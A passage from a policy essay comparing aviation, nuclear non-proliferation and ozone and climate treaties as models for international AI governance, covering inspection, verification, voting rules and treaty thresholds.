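National regulators would inspect their own companies, because foreign inspectors might learn how to build the most advanced models. Countries without the necessary staff could ask the international organisation to inspect for them. Keeping inspections national should make the plan easier for rival powers to accept, but other countries would have to rely on the home regulator, as they did with the 737 MAX.

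The import ban would be hard to enforce. An aircraft carries a registration mark and has to land somewhere, but an AI model can help design a machine part or write a program without leaving any sign in the product. Trager and colleagues accept that software is harder to control than physical goods and expect export controls to need further development.

Market power is another difficulty. The FAA could put pressure on Mexico because the United States is the world's largest market for air services. An AI agreement would most need to bind the United States and China, and other countries would probably find these two the hardest to shut out of their markets. Certification might therefore work better for bringing smaller countries up to a standard that both powers had already accepted than for getting either power to accept one.

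### How far the comparison holds

*Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* describes ICAO's standards, audits and accident investigation as a mature system, but concludes that AI governance cannot simply copy existing institutions. Aviation had at least three advantages that AI mostly lacks.

Airlines and aircraft makers have a strong commercial interest in safety, because a crash can frighten passengers away from the whole industry. AI companies would also suffer from a disaster, but they can gain a lot by releasing a model before their rivals, and much of the harm could fall on people who never used it. Trager and colleagues think that the interests of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council differ somewhat in AI but are similar in aviation. China's aviation law, for example, accepts foreign crew licences that meet ICAO's minimum, even from a rival country.

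ICAO's record suggests that shared interests matter more than good procedures. It sets safety standards, but it has struggled to limit aircraft emissions, where countries are tempted to free-ride. After the EU lost patience and tried to charge foreign airlines for their emissions, ICAO members compromised on a scheme to offset them. China and Russia declined to join its voluntary first phase, which runs through 2026, though they said they would take part once it became mandatory in 2027. An AI body that copied ICAO's voting rules could still get results closer to ICAO's on emissions than on safety.

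Crashes are also hard to hide. Article 26 of the Convention requires a country to investigate serious accidents on its territory and lets the country where the aircraft is registered send observers. Investigators usually have wreckage and flight recorders to examine, and ICAO can turn their findings into new standards. After the Medicare breach, by contrast, Australia had to rely on OpenAI's own account. Countries could agree on AI investigations modelled on Article 26, but developers would first have to keep suitable records and report incidents promptly.

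Finally, aircraft change slowly enough for a two-year standard-setting process to keep up. The Convention exempts an aircraft type from a new airworthiness standard if its maker submits the prototype for certification within three years of the standard's adoption. That is reasonable for a machine that may fly for decades, but in AI it could cover several generations of models. An AI body could still borrow ICAO's rule that silence means consent, which would avoid a long wait for ratification of each new standard. But most of ICAO's two years are spent before that stage, while experts draft the standard and governments comment on it.

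## How nuclear agreements set limits and check them

Nuclear agreements depend much more on inspection than aviation agreements do. Most governments want safe flights even without a treaty, but some want the weapons that nuclear agreements require them to give up. In 1963, President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Nine have them today, although Kennedy's forecast does not show what would have happened without treaties.

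### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, and it offered to give them up. Bernard Baruch, its delegate to a new United Nations commission on atomic energy, proposed an International Atomic Development Authority. Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946) reproduces the speech. The Authority would:

- own or manage all atomic activities that could threaten world security
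- license and inspect the rest
- control the world's uranium and thorium
- be the only body allowed to do research on atomic explosives

Baruch argued that this would make inspection easier. If the Authority alone could lawfully run dangerous plants, inspectors would know that anyone else running one was breaking the law, without having to work out what the plant was for.

The United States proposed to stop making bombs and dispose of its stock only after the controls were working. The permanent members of the Security Council would also lose the power to veto punishment for violators. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed reversing the order and keeping the veto. States would first ban atomic weapons and destroy all stocks within three months of ratification, according to an American summary in an archive kept by ICAAD, a human rights organisation.

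Whether disarmament or controls came first, one side would be exposed. Disarming first meant the United States would lose its bombs before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building some, while starting with controls meant the Soviet Union would open its mines and plants to foreigners when the Americans still had their bombs. Baruch's plan had stages, but an international commission would decide when each was complete, as Gromyko reported to Moscow in *Telegram, Gromyko to Cde. Dekanozov* (1946). The Soviet Union could expect to be outvoted on that commission. The UN commission approved Baruch's recommendations at the end of 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan then needed the approval of the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto, and it had failed by early 1947.

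The two sides argued about the order of steps in the Baruch Plan, but a better order might not have saved it, because at least one side was probably not looking for an agreement. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* draws on Stalin's papers, which show that he accepted permanent international inspection in November 1946, after the Americans had criticised the Soviet proposal for leaving it out. But he had started a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, and Gromyko said forty years later that Stalin would never have given it up.

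An AI agreement would face the same sequencing problem if a leading country offered to slow down only after inspectors had started work in its rival's data centres.

### The exchange in the Non-Proliferation Treaty

President Eisenhower's 1953 "Atoms for Peace" proposal led to the creation of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in 1957. The IAEA promotes civilian nuclear technology and checks that states do not use it for weapons. Its Board of Governors has 35 seats, of which 13 go to states with advanced nuclear technology and 22 are elected by the wider membership (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024, *Governing dual-use technologies*).

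The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 sets different rules for two groups of states. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China, which had all tested a nuclear weapon before 1967, may keep their weapons but must negotiate towards disarmament in good faith. All other members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons and accept IAEA safeguards. In return, they get access to civilian nuclear technology.

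The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty needed 43 ratifications to take effect, including those of the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain, so the two main rivals were bound from the day it began in 1970. About 190 states now belong. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined. Leaving requires only three months' notice, and North Korea announced in 2003 that it was doing so. Findings from statistical studies differ on how much the treaty itself limited the spread of nuclear weapons.

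Offering technology in exchange for restraint risks helping the recipient build a weapon. India's first nuclear test, in 1974, used plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Suppliers can reduce this risk because most nuclear power stations run on uranium that is not enriched enough for a bomb. Ho and colleagues raised the idea of rewarding members of an AI agreement with access to AI. This carries a greater risk because safe uses of AI are harder to separate from dangerous ones. A model that can help a chemist design a medicine may also be able to help design a poison.

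### How safeguards work

The IAEA checks a country's nuclear material in five steps:

1. **Declaration.** The state tells the IAEA what nuclear material it has and where, and supplies the design of each plant.
2. **Material accounting.** Plant operators measure what comes in, what goes out and what is left, and the state reports the figures.
3. **Seals and cameras.** These show whether anyone has opened a container or moved material between visits. The IAEA calls an unbroken record "continuity of knowledge".
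4. **Inspection.** Inspectors count and weigh items, take samples and compare the results with the state's reports.
5. **Report.** The IAEA's Director General reports to the Board. If the Board finds that a state has broken its obligations, it must inform the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions or authorise force. The IAEA cannot punish anyone itself.

The accounting in step 2 is simple in principle. Suppose a plant starts the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 40 kg and ships 30 kg. It should have 110 kg. If it has only 109 kg, inspectors must decide whether measurement error explains the missing kilogram.

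The IAEA judges how much a loss matters using a "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which a state might be able to make one bomb. For uranium, the agency counts only uranium-235, the form that sustains a chain reaction. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235.

| Material | Significant quantity |
|---|---|
| Plutonium | 8 kg |
| Highly enriched uranium (at least 20% uranium-235) | 25 kg of uranium-235 |
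| Low-enriched uranium (less than 20%) | 75 kg of uranium-235 |

The IAEA aims to detect the loss of a significant quantity of separated plutonium or fresh highly enriched uranium within a month, because a state could turn either into a bomb quickly. It allows a year for low-enriched uranium.

The missing kilogram in the example is well below 8 kg, but large plants are harder to check. A plant that processes 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1% could be wrong by 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. Accounting alone can't rule out the theft of enough plutonium for a bomb from such a plant, so inspectors rely more on cameras, seals and frequent visits.

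### Iraq's hidden programme and the Additional Protocol

Iraq was a party to the NPT, and the IAEA regularly inspected the material it had declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors given much wider powers by the Security Council found a large secret uranium enrichment programme. Some of the work took place at Tuwaitha, a research complex that IAEA inspectors had been visiting for years. Until then, the IAEA had checked that Iraq's declaration was correct but had done little to check that it was complete.

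The IAEA responded with the Additional Protocol of 1997. States that accept it must declare much more, including uranium mines, factories that make parts for enrichment machines, and some research that uses no nuclear material. Inspectors can visit more places, often with 24 hours' notice, and can wipe surfaces for traces of undeclared material. Accepting a protocol is voluntary, and about 140 states have one in force. Iran applied one for several years without ratifying it.

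Even with better inspections, the first warning of a violation may come from someone other than an inspector. Wasil and colleagues recount that an Iranian opposition group exposed the country's secret nuclear work in 2002, and that IAEA inspectors then confirmed violations. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors, and it took defectors to reveal that the Soviet Union was breaking it. An AI agreement would face a similar problem with undeclared data centres and secret projects inside declared ones. It would probably need to protect employees who report violations, and to have inspectors who can follow up on their reports.

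### Tlatelolco, a regional agreement that others copied

The Treaty of Tlatelolco, which Latin American states signed in 1967, was the first to ban nuclear weapons from a populated region. Its members may not make, test, acquire or host them, and they accept IAEA safeguards. Negotiations began after the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when Soviet missiles in Cuba brought the world close to nuclear war.

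The Treaty of Tlatelolco, which bans nuclear weapons in Latin America and the Caribbean, would take effect only when every state in the region had ratified it, but any state could waive that condition for itself. This let willing governments start early while leaving room for the others to join. Argentina and Brazil, which had the region's most advanced nuclear programmes, became full members only in 1994, after they had set up a joint agency to inspect each other.

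The South Pacific copied the idea of a nuclear-weapon-free zone in 1985, followed by Southeast Asia in 1995, Africa in 1996 and Central Asia in 2006. More than 100 states now belong to such zones.

Tlatelolco took no weapons away from the states that already had them, and the Soviet Union's arsenal went on growing until the 1980s. In a separate protocol, the five nuclear powers in the NPT promised not to use nuclear weapons against Tlatelolco's members. Most of those members had never tried to build a bomb. Argentina and Brazil had nuclear programmes, but they made peace over them before joining fully, so the treaty was probably not the main reason for their restraint.

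Countries without frontier AI developers could make a similar agreement. They might refuse to host unlicensed AI training, or set common conditions for foreign models. This could protect them from some uses of AI, but American and Chinese companies could keep building more capable models at home.

### Limits and inspections in 2026

New START, the last treaty limiting the American and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired on 5 February 2026. It had capped each side at 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers, according to NTD's *US–Russia New START Treaty Expires, Ending Binding Limits on Strategic Nuclear Arms* (2026). The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* notes that these weapons are without a treaty cap for the first time since 1972.

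The inspections had ended well before the limits did. Both countries paused them during the COVID-19 pandemic, and Russia then refused to resume them. In 2023, Russia suspended its participation in the treaty, citing Western support for Ukraine, but said it would respect the numerical limits. Without inspections, the United States had less evidence that Russia was complying. The inspections stopped because relations between the two countries had collapsed over other issues; neither government had complained that the inspectors' methods did not work.

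On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's Board found that Iran had broken its safeguards obligations. The same day, Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June, but Israel started bombing Iran's nuclear sites that day, and the United States later joined in. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the IAEA still did not know exactly where the plant was.

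Iran suspended cooperation in late June 2025 under a new law. Inspectors later returned to many of the sites that the bombs had missed, but they stopped all fieldwork in February 2026, when another war began. In June 2026, the IAEA (2026) said it had lost continuity of knowledge over the material at the bombed sites, including 440 kg of uranium enriched up to 60%. At that level, the stock contains about 264 kg of uranium-235, more than ten significant quantities. The IAEA aims to detect the loss of such material within a month. It had not seen this stock for 17 months when Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, reported on the Board's November meeting. In the previous quarter, inspectors had visited only the undamaged Bushehr power station.

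The IAEA Board reported Iran to the Security Council on 9 September 2026, by 23 votes to 3, with 8 abstentions. According to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026), the Council is unlikely to act because Russia and China, which both have vetoes, opposed the decision. The Council imposed sanctions after a similar report under the same procedure in 2006, but relations between the great powers have since changed, and Baruch's 1946 complaint about the veto still applies.

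Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026) reports that Iran blames the attacks for its non-compliance. The attacks do not explain the Board's original finding, which came a day before the bombing. Iran has a stronger argument about inspectors' access since then, although Western governments say the IAEA sees no technical obstacle to inspecting the damaged sites. Other states may also conclude that telling inspectors where a facility is can help an enemy bomb it. A register of large AI data centres could raise the same fear.

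An earlier agreement with Iran, reached in 2015, failed for a different reason. Iran limited its nuclear programme and accepted extensive inspections in return for relief from sanctions. The United States withdrew in 2018, while the IAEA was still reporting that Iran was complying, and Iran then gradually stopped keeping to the limits. Inspections that reassure other governments don't guarantee that the inspected state will keep receiving what it was promised.

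The NPT's members meet about every five years to review the treaty. Their 2026 conference, which ended in May, was the third in a row to end without an agreed document. Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) describes the main obstacle as a sentence saying that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. The United States insisted on keeping it, while Iran rejected it and wanted the document to condemn the attacks on its facilities. Disputes over Ukraine and the Middle East had blocked the previous two documents. Goodman's *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* (2026) argues that the conferences should not focus on such regional issues. But the document needs every member's agreement, so any member can insist on addressing one. The treaty remains in force, and inspections elsewhere do not depend on the conference.

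### The argument over an "IAEA for AI"

Calls for an AI agency modelled on the IAEA became prominent in 2023. That May, OpenAI's leaders, including chief executive Sam Altman, wrote that the most capable AI projects would eventually need a similar agency with the power to inspect and audit them. The AI researchers Rumman Chowdhury and Gary Marcus also called for an international body. Backovsky and Bryson, who defend the comparison in *Going Nuclear?*, list Bill Drexel, Michael Depp, Ian Stewart, Matt Korda and Divyansh Kaushik among the critics.

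One objection to using nuclear governance as a model for AI is that it started slowly and its lessons came mainly from crises. The IAEA opened 12 years after Hiroshima. Backovsky and Bryson accept that AI governance cannot wait that long, but they see nothing wrong with learning from mistakes.

Critics also argue that everyone understands how a nuclear weapon causes harm, while how AI might cause a disaster is uncertain. Wasil (2024), in *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?*, similarly argues that governments could agree to create the IAEA partly because Hiroshima had shown them the danger, whereas experts still dispute whether, when and how advanced AI would threaten global security. Backovsky and Bryson do not really answer this objection, which matters because inspectors need to know what to look for.

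Another objection is that AI spreads more easily than nuclear technology because it is digital. Backovsky and Bryson reply that computing still needs machines, buildings and energy, and that American controls on exports of advanced chips already resemble those on nuclear equipment. This is a good answer for training a frontier model, which takes a lot of hardware, but a weaker one for running a finished model, which takes far less.

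Unlike critics who credit American power alone, Backovsky and Bryson think that limiting nuclear weapons also took international cooperation. They admire the IAEA for combining technical skill with political independence, and point to 2003, when its head contradicted the United States by reporting that inspectors had found no weapons of mass destruction in Iraq. The United States invaded anyway, which shows that an independent agency cannot make a great power act on its findings.

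Wasil reaches a similar conclusion from the international agency that inspects for chemical weapons. The agency suspended some of Syria's membership rights in 2021, but Russia blocked tougher measures in the Security Council. Wasil still supports inspections because they give governments information they could not otherwise trust. He also suggests that an AI agreement need not last forever if it gives researchers, perhaps in a joint international laboratory, enough time to learn how to build very advanced AI safely.

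The two sides sometimes have different agencies in mind. Some people want inspectors who look for secret AI projects, while others want a body that sets safety standards or shares the benefits of AI. The IAEA does all of these for nuclear technology, but an AI agency would not have to. For example, the plan by Trager and colleagues to certify national regulators leaves most inspections to individual countries.

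### Comparing nuclear material with the ingredients of AI

Safeguards work largely because a bomb needs fissile material, meaning plutonium or highly enriched uranium. AI has no single equivalent. A frontier model depends on chips, on algorithms (the methods for training and running it) and on weights, the numbers set during training and stored in files.

| | Fissile material | Chips | Weights | Algorithms |
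|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Production** | Large, specialised plants | A few very advanced factories | Many chips, for a frontier model | Researchers, and chips for experiments |
| **Can someone copy it?** | No | No | Yes, like any file | Yes, from a paper or a conversation |
| **Can inspectors count it?** | Yes, by weighing and sampling | Yes, one by one | Not reliably, because of copies | No |
| **Signs of hidden stocks** | Radiation and chemical traces | Sales records, buildings and power use | Few | Few |
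| **Amount that matters** | Physics sets a rough minimum | Changes as algorithms improve | One copy | One person who knows the method |

Chips are the closest match to uranium in AI, and inspectors could follow them from the factory to the data centre much as the IAEA follows nuclear material. START I, an American-Soviet treaty, went further and stationed inspectors around the clock at certain sites, where they checked every vehicle large enough to carry a missile. Chips are much easier to smuggle than missiles, but a frontier project needs thousands of them in working order. Telling what chips are doing is harder than tracking them, since the same chips can train a dangerous model or run an online shop. Researchers are testing ways for the chips themselves to help inspectors find out.

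Material accounting would not work for model weights. A careful stocktaking may reveal a theft of plutonium because less of it remains in the plant, whereas copying a model's weights leaves the original file in place. Inspectors could check how well a developer protects its files, but they could not recover every copy after a theft. Those checks would also serve no purpose once a developer had published the weights.

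Algorithms are even harder to control. Baruch wanted to let only an international body do research on atomic explosives, and a similar rule for AI would have to cover work that people can do in any university and discuss in private. Better algorithms also weaken controls on chips. Suppose an agreement covers data centres with at least 1,000 advanced chips, and improved methods halve the computing needed for a given capability every year. After three years, 125 chips could do what once took 1,000, and the agreement would not cover a data centre of that size.

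The IAEA can keep the same significant quantities for decades, but an AI agreement would have to lower its limits repeatedly, and each reduction would bring more ordinary computing under inspection. Baruch foresaw a milder version of this problem and wanted the line between dangerous and harmless atomic work to stay open to revision.

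## How the ozone and climate treaties worked

Ozone-depleting chemicals and greenhouse gases harm every country, whichever one emits them, so each state is tempted to rely on others' cuts instead of making its own. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 controls chemicals that damage the ozone layer, which blocks most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 and the Paris Agreement of 2015 both aim to limit climate change, but in very different ways.

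| | Montreal | Kyoto | Paris |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who has limits** | All members, with a delay for poorer states | Industrialised states only | Each member sets its own |
| **How limits change** | Members vote, and the result binds all of them | Members negotiate and ratify an amendment | Each member makes a new pledge every five years |
| **Trade measures against outsiders** | Yes | No | No |
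| **If a member misses its limit** | Usually help, possibly loss of treaty privileges | Deeper cuts in the next period | No penalty |
| **In force since** | 1989 | 2005 | 2016 |

### Montreal's limits and how members tightened them

The original treaty, published in the Official Journal of the European Communities as *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1988), set a modest schedule for cutting chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. Members had to hold their consumption at 1986 levels from mid-1989, then cut it to 80% of that level from July 1993 and 50% from July 1998. They soon agreed to much faster cuts. The consolidated text, *1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987), sets the limit for richer members at zero from 1996, except for uses that members agree are essential.

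The Montreal Protocol calls a change to its existing limits an adjustment. Expert panels review the science and the available technology at least every four years, and members then try to agree on new limits by consensus. If they fail, two-thirds of those voting can decide, as long as they include a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the others. The new limit normally binds every member, including those that voted against it, six months after formal notice. A state that cannot accept an adjustment has to leave the treaty, whereas ICAO members can opt out of a new aviation standard.

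Adjustments work only for chemicals the treaty already covers. Adding a new one takes an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it. An adjustment from November 2018 took effect for Canada about seven months later, according to the Canada Treaty Series' *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (2023). The Kigali Amendment of October 2016 added HFCs, refrigerants that replaced CFCs but warm the climate. It took effect for Canada more than two years later, according to the Canada Treaty Series' *Amendment to the Montreal Protocol on substances that deplete the ozone layer* (2019).

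The Montreal Protocol could take effect only after at least 11 states had ratified it, and those states had to account for two-thirds of the world's 1986 consumption of the chemicals it controlled. This meant that no large consumer had to cut back while most of the others carried on as before.

Members also had to ban imports of the controlled chemicals from non-members within a year, and later imports of products that contained them. An accounting rule discouraged exports to non-members. A state's consumption meant its production plus imports minus exports, but from 1993 it could no longer subtract exports to non-members. A country that made 100 tonnes and sold 30 to a non-member would be counted as consuming 100 tonnes, not 70. Such penalties can keep a large treaty together, as Barrett's model predicts. Members could exempt a non-member that proved it was keeping to the limits, so a state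 could avoid the import bans without joining.

Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kg of the controlled chemicals per person a year could delay each step by ten years. The 1987 text promised them technical help but set up no fund. Members added one in 1990 to cover the extra cost of switching to other chemicals. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. The timing suggests the money mattered, although the trade restrictions were also starting to take effect.

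### How much of the ozone recovery is due to the treaty

Every country has ratified the Montreal Protocol. The ozone hole is a thinning of the ozone layer that appears over the Antarctic each year. *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*, from the UN's weather agency, the WMO, reports that ozone-depleting substances there have fallen by about a third since their peak around 2000, relative to their level before the ozone hole. If current policies continue, ozone should return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world and 2066 over the Antarctic.

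In 2026, unusual weather still made the ozone hole the seventh largest in 48 years of records. At its largest it covered 10.5 million square miles, and a scientist quoted by NOAA (2026), the American ocean and atmosphere agency, said it could have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger if ozone-depleting chemicals had stayed at their 2000 peak. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reports research suggesting that recovery could be delayed by up to a decade, partly because of emissions from feedstocks, chemicals that factories turn into other products. The treaty's production limits exclude feedstocks.

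Conditions favoured the treaty. A small number of companies made most of the world's CFCs, and the American firm DuPont made about a quarter. Substitutes were expected soon for many uses, and a company that had one could profit from a ban on the old product. The United States had already banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978, so American manufacturers wanted foreign competitors to face limits too. American officials also estimated that cutting CFCs would benefit the country far more than it cost, even if it acted alone. If they were right, the United States, the largest consumer of CFCs, did not face a prisoner's dilemma.

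These conditions explain why states signed the treaty, but they don't explain the phase-out that followed as well. The American spray-can ban did not cover refrigerators, foam or solvents, and world CFC production was growing again by the mid-1980s. In 1987 companies still lacked replacements for some uses, yet by 1996 rich countries had largely stopped using newly produced CFCs. The treaty's deadlines probably pushed companies to develop substitutes sooner, but nobody can measure how much sooner.

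Members of the Montreal Protocol report their own figures, and the treaty has no inspectors like the IAEA's, but scientists can check the world total by measuring the air. In 2018 they found that emissions of one banned CFC were rising again, and later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell after the Chinese authorities acted against illegal production.

### Kyoto and the Senate's conditions

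Kyoto required industrialised states to cut their combined greenhouse gas emissions to about 5% below 1990 levels between 2008 and 2012. In 1995, before discussing any numbers, governments agreed on negotiating instructions, known as the Berlin Mandate, that ruled out new commitments for developing countries. The US administration accepted this, but it also needed two-thirds of the senators present to approve the treaty.

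In June 1997, six months before the final talks in Kyoto, Robert Byrd, a Democrat from the coal state of West Virginia, introduced a resolution with the Republican Chuck Hagel. The U.S. Senate's *Roll Call Vote 105th Congress* (1997) records that it passed on 25 July by 95 votes to 0, with five senators not voting. In the text, the U.S. Senate's *S. Res. 98* (1997), senators declared that the United States should not sign any climate agreement that:

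- set new limits for industrialised states without also setting new, specific and scheduled limits for developing countries in the same period
- would seriously harm the American economy

Senators wanted any climate treaty that needed their approval to come with an explanation of the laws it would require and a detailed estimate of its costs. They also called for a bipartisan group of senators to monitor the talks.

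The resolution was not legally binding. Hagel explained in the debate, published in the Congressional Record as *Expressing Sense of Senate Regarding U.N. Framework Convention on Climate Change* (1997), that it was meant to change the course of the negotiations. He argued that negotiating a treaty with no hope of ratification did nothing for the country's credibility. Although the vote was unanimous, the senators disagreed widely. Hagel doubted that global warming was a problem, while John Kerry, who also voted for the resolution, supported a climate treaty.

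The negotiations did not change course. Tim Wirth, the chief American negotiator, told senators that the Kyoto treaty was very unlikely to include developing countries, according to a speech in the Congressional Record. On 22 October, President Clinton promised to accept no binding duties unless important developing nations took part meaningfully, a pledge that the Illinois General Assembly later quoted in a resolution. Hagel, Kerry and four other senators were on the delegation in Kyoto, according to Byrd in the Congressional Record's *Global Climate Change* (1998). The negotiators therefore knew what the Senate wanted, but the treaty still set no limits for developing countries.

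President Clinton signed the Kyoto Protocol in 1998 but never sent it to the Senate, and in 2001 President Bush also chose not to send it, according to *Kyoto Anniversary* by the Competitive Enterprise Institute, which opposed the treaty.

In Putnam's terms, the Senate had announced its win-set, but doing so strengthens a negotiator only if the other side would rather give way than lose the deal. Developing countries already had their exemption in writing, and rich countries had caused most of the warming. The Senate might have had more influence if it had set its conditions before the Berlin Mandate. The resolution may also have changed little, since 34 senators could have blocked the treaty anyway.

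The Byrd-Hagel resolution remained relevant after Kyoto because it covered agreements reached there "or thereafter". More than a decade later, *Senate's Byrd-Hagel Resolution Should Guide Global Warming Discussion in Copenhagen*, from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, used it to argue against a successor treaty.

Kyoto's participation threshold caused a problem by making the treaty depend on Russia. At least 55 states had to ratify, including industrialised states with 55% of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. The United States had about 36% of those emissions and Russia about 17%, so once the United States had refused, the other industrialised states had only 47% without Russia. Russia ratified in late 2004, after the EU had agreed to terms for Russia's entry into the World Trade Organization. A threshold can therefore give a late joiner a chance to ask for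 something in return.

### Paris and its pledges

The Paris Agreement requires every state to make a climate pledge but lets each state decide how much to pledge. States report on their emissions and progress every two years. Every five years, after governments have reviewed the world's overall progress, each state submits a new pledge that should go further than its last. A committee can advise a state that falls behind but cannot punish it.

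American politics influenced this design. The agreement set no binding emissions targets, so President Obama could join without a Senate vote. In the final hours, American officials had "shall" changed to "should" in a sentence on rich countries' targets. A president could also withdraw the country without a Senate vote. The United States left under Donald Trump in November 2020, rejoined under Joe Biden in February 2021 and left again under Trump in January 2026.

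When governments adopted the agreement, the world was heading for roughly 3 to 3.5°C of warming by 2100. The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) updates its projections every year:

| UNEP report | On current policies | If states meet their pledges |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 3.1°C | 2.6–2.8°C |
| 2025 | 2.8°C | 2.3–2.5°C |
| 2026 | 2.8°C | 2.6°C |

The figures for 2024 come from IIASA's *New climate pledges only slightly lower dangerous global warming projections* (2025), and those for 2025 come from UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025, Key Messages* (2025). For 2026, UNEP's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026) gives the projection under current policies, and Hürriyet Daily News' *World falling ‘dangerously short’ on climate action* gives the one based on pledges.

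Much of the 2025 improvement in projected warming was not real progress. Dawn's *World on track to dangerous warming, says UN* (2025) reported that 0.1°C came from UNEP's new methods and another 0.1°C from Biden-era pledges that the United States was unlikely to keep. UNEP expected the American withdrawal to add back about 0.1°C. Inside Climate News' *New UN Report Warns of Lagging Climate Action* reported that the United States also asked UNEP to remove American data from the 2025 report, and that UNEP's head refused.

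Climate Action Tracker's independent *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026) projects 2.7°C of warming under current policies and finds that progress has stalled for five years. The projection falls to 2.1°C if governments also meet their binding long-term targets, but many of those targets are decades away, and future leaders will have to meet them.

Many states also missed the deadline for their 2035 targets. Only 60 of the 193 members had submitted or announced targets by 30 September 2025, according to Health Policy Watch's *World on track for 2.8C warming as Paris Agreement overshoot now inevitable*. About two-thirds of countries have now made new pledges. Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026) reports that these pledges would together cut emissions by 11–15% between 2025 and 2035. The most ambitious path UNEP still considers possible requires a 45% cut, and even then warming would pass 1.5°C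 before falling.

The Paris Agreement may still have helped. Emissions grew by 1.7% a year from 1990 to 2015, but have grown by 0.8% a year since 2016. UNEP finds evidence that climate policies reduce emissions, but solar and wind power have also spread faster than even optimists expected. The agreement's effect is hard to isolate because governments might have adopted some of those policies without it, and it may have encouraged some of the investment in clean energy.

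### The IPCC and its summaries

WMO and UNEP set up the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) in 1988 to give governments a shared account of the science. Its volunteer scientists assess published studies, but the panel does no research of its own and does not recommend policies. Other experts and governments comment on the drafts. Government delegates then go through the summary line by line with the authors and approve it by consensus. They accept the much longer chapters as a whole, and the authors keep the summary consistent with them.

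Governments cannot easily disown a summary they have approved, but they can weaken its wording. Keith Shine, a lead author, complained in 1995 that policymakers "have the final say in what goes into a scientists' report". The quotation reached the Congressional Record through an article by Fred Singer, who rejected the evidence for dangerous warming. It leaves out that authors can resist changes that contradict their chapters.

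Like the IPCC, the UN's scientific panel on AI has scientists assess the evidence and leaves decisions to governments. Even a widely shared assessment may not persuade a government that expects the resulting policies to hurt it. The IPCC had already found "a discernible human influence" on the climate when Senator Chuck Hagel told the Senate that scientists were not close to establishing that there was a problem.

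The Montreal Protocol's scientific panel may be a better model for AI. Scientists write and approve its summary themselves, and their findings go to member countries that can tighten binding limits by vote. The panel is not especially fast, though. NOAA's timetable for the current assessment runs from 2024 to the end of 2026, with two rounds of drafts and outside review. An AI panel would need to publish short updates between full assessments.

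### Applying the designs to AI

The Montreal Protocol's adjustment procedure is probably its most useful part for AI. If a treaty required safety tests for models trained with more than a set amount of computing, members could vote to lower that amount as algorithms improved, without ratifying the treaty again. A new kind of danger might still need an amendment, as HFCs did, so the original treaty would have to define its subject broadly.

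Voting rules would be harder to copy. Montreal first required the majority in a vote to adjust its controls to represent at least half of its members' consumption of ozone-depleting chemicals. If votes depended on AI computing power in the same way, the United States, which has more than two-thirds of it, could block any change, but China could not. If the treaty took effect once countries with two-thirds of computing power had joined, it could also start with the United States and a few small countries but without China. Naming the states that must ratify, as the Non-Proliferation Treaty did, would be safer. Montreal later required a majority in each of two groups of countries, and an AI treaty could adapt this rule by requiring separate majorities among countries that build frontier AI and countries that only use it.

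Trade measures against non-members worked for CFCs partly because customs officers could identify the chemicals and many of the products containing them. The treaty also required members to consider banning goods made with CFCs but not containing them, such as electronics cleaned with a CFC solvent, but in 1993 they decided this was not feasible. A ban on products designed with an unlicensed AI model would run into the same difficulty. Access to chips and cloud computing would be easier to restrict. The EU's charge on the carbon emitted in making certain imports is another attempt to influence how foreign goods are made.

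Under the ozone treaty, rich countries paid poorer ones to give up CFCs because growing use in poorer countries could have cancelled out the cuts made by rich ones. But most poorer countries have no frontier AI companies to restrain, so an AI fund would mainly pay for trained regulators, incident reporting and access to tested models. This could make an agreement fairer and bring in more members, but it would do little to slow a race between the two leading countries.

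Self-reporting would also be less reliable for AI. Scientists could detect illegal CFCs by measuring the air, without visiting a factory, but there is no equivalent test for a secret training run.

These treaties took many years. Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned in 1974 that CFCs could destroy ozone, 13 years before states signed the Montreal Protocol and 15 years before its first limits applied. For Kyoto, 18 years passed between the IPCC's first report in 1990 and the start of the period its targets covered. The quickest stretch was the 28 months between May 1985, when British scientists reported the ozone hole, and the signing in Montreal. Before the ozone hole report, states had already discussed limits on CFCs for several years and agreed on the Vienna Convention of March 1985, a framework treaty for research and exchanging information. Governments that are not ready to limit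 AI could prepare in the same way, by agreeing now on definitions, reporting and a voting procedure.

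## What statistical studies of treaties find

Countries have concluded more than 250,000 treaties, and the famous ones are not a fair sample. Statistical studies cover many more treaties, but separating a treaty's effects from the reasons states had for joining it is difficult.
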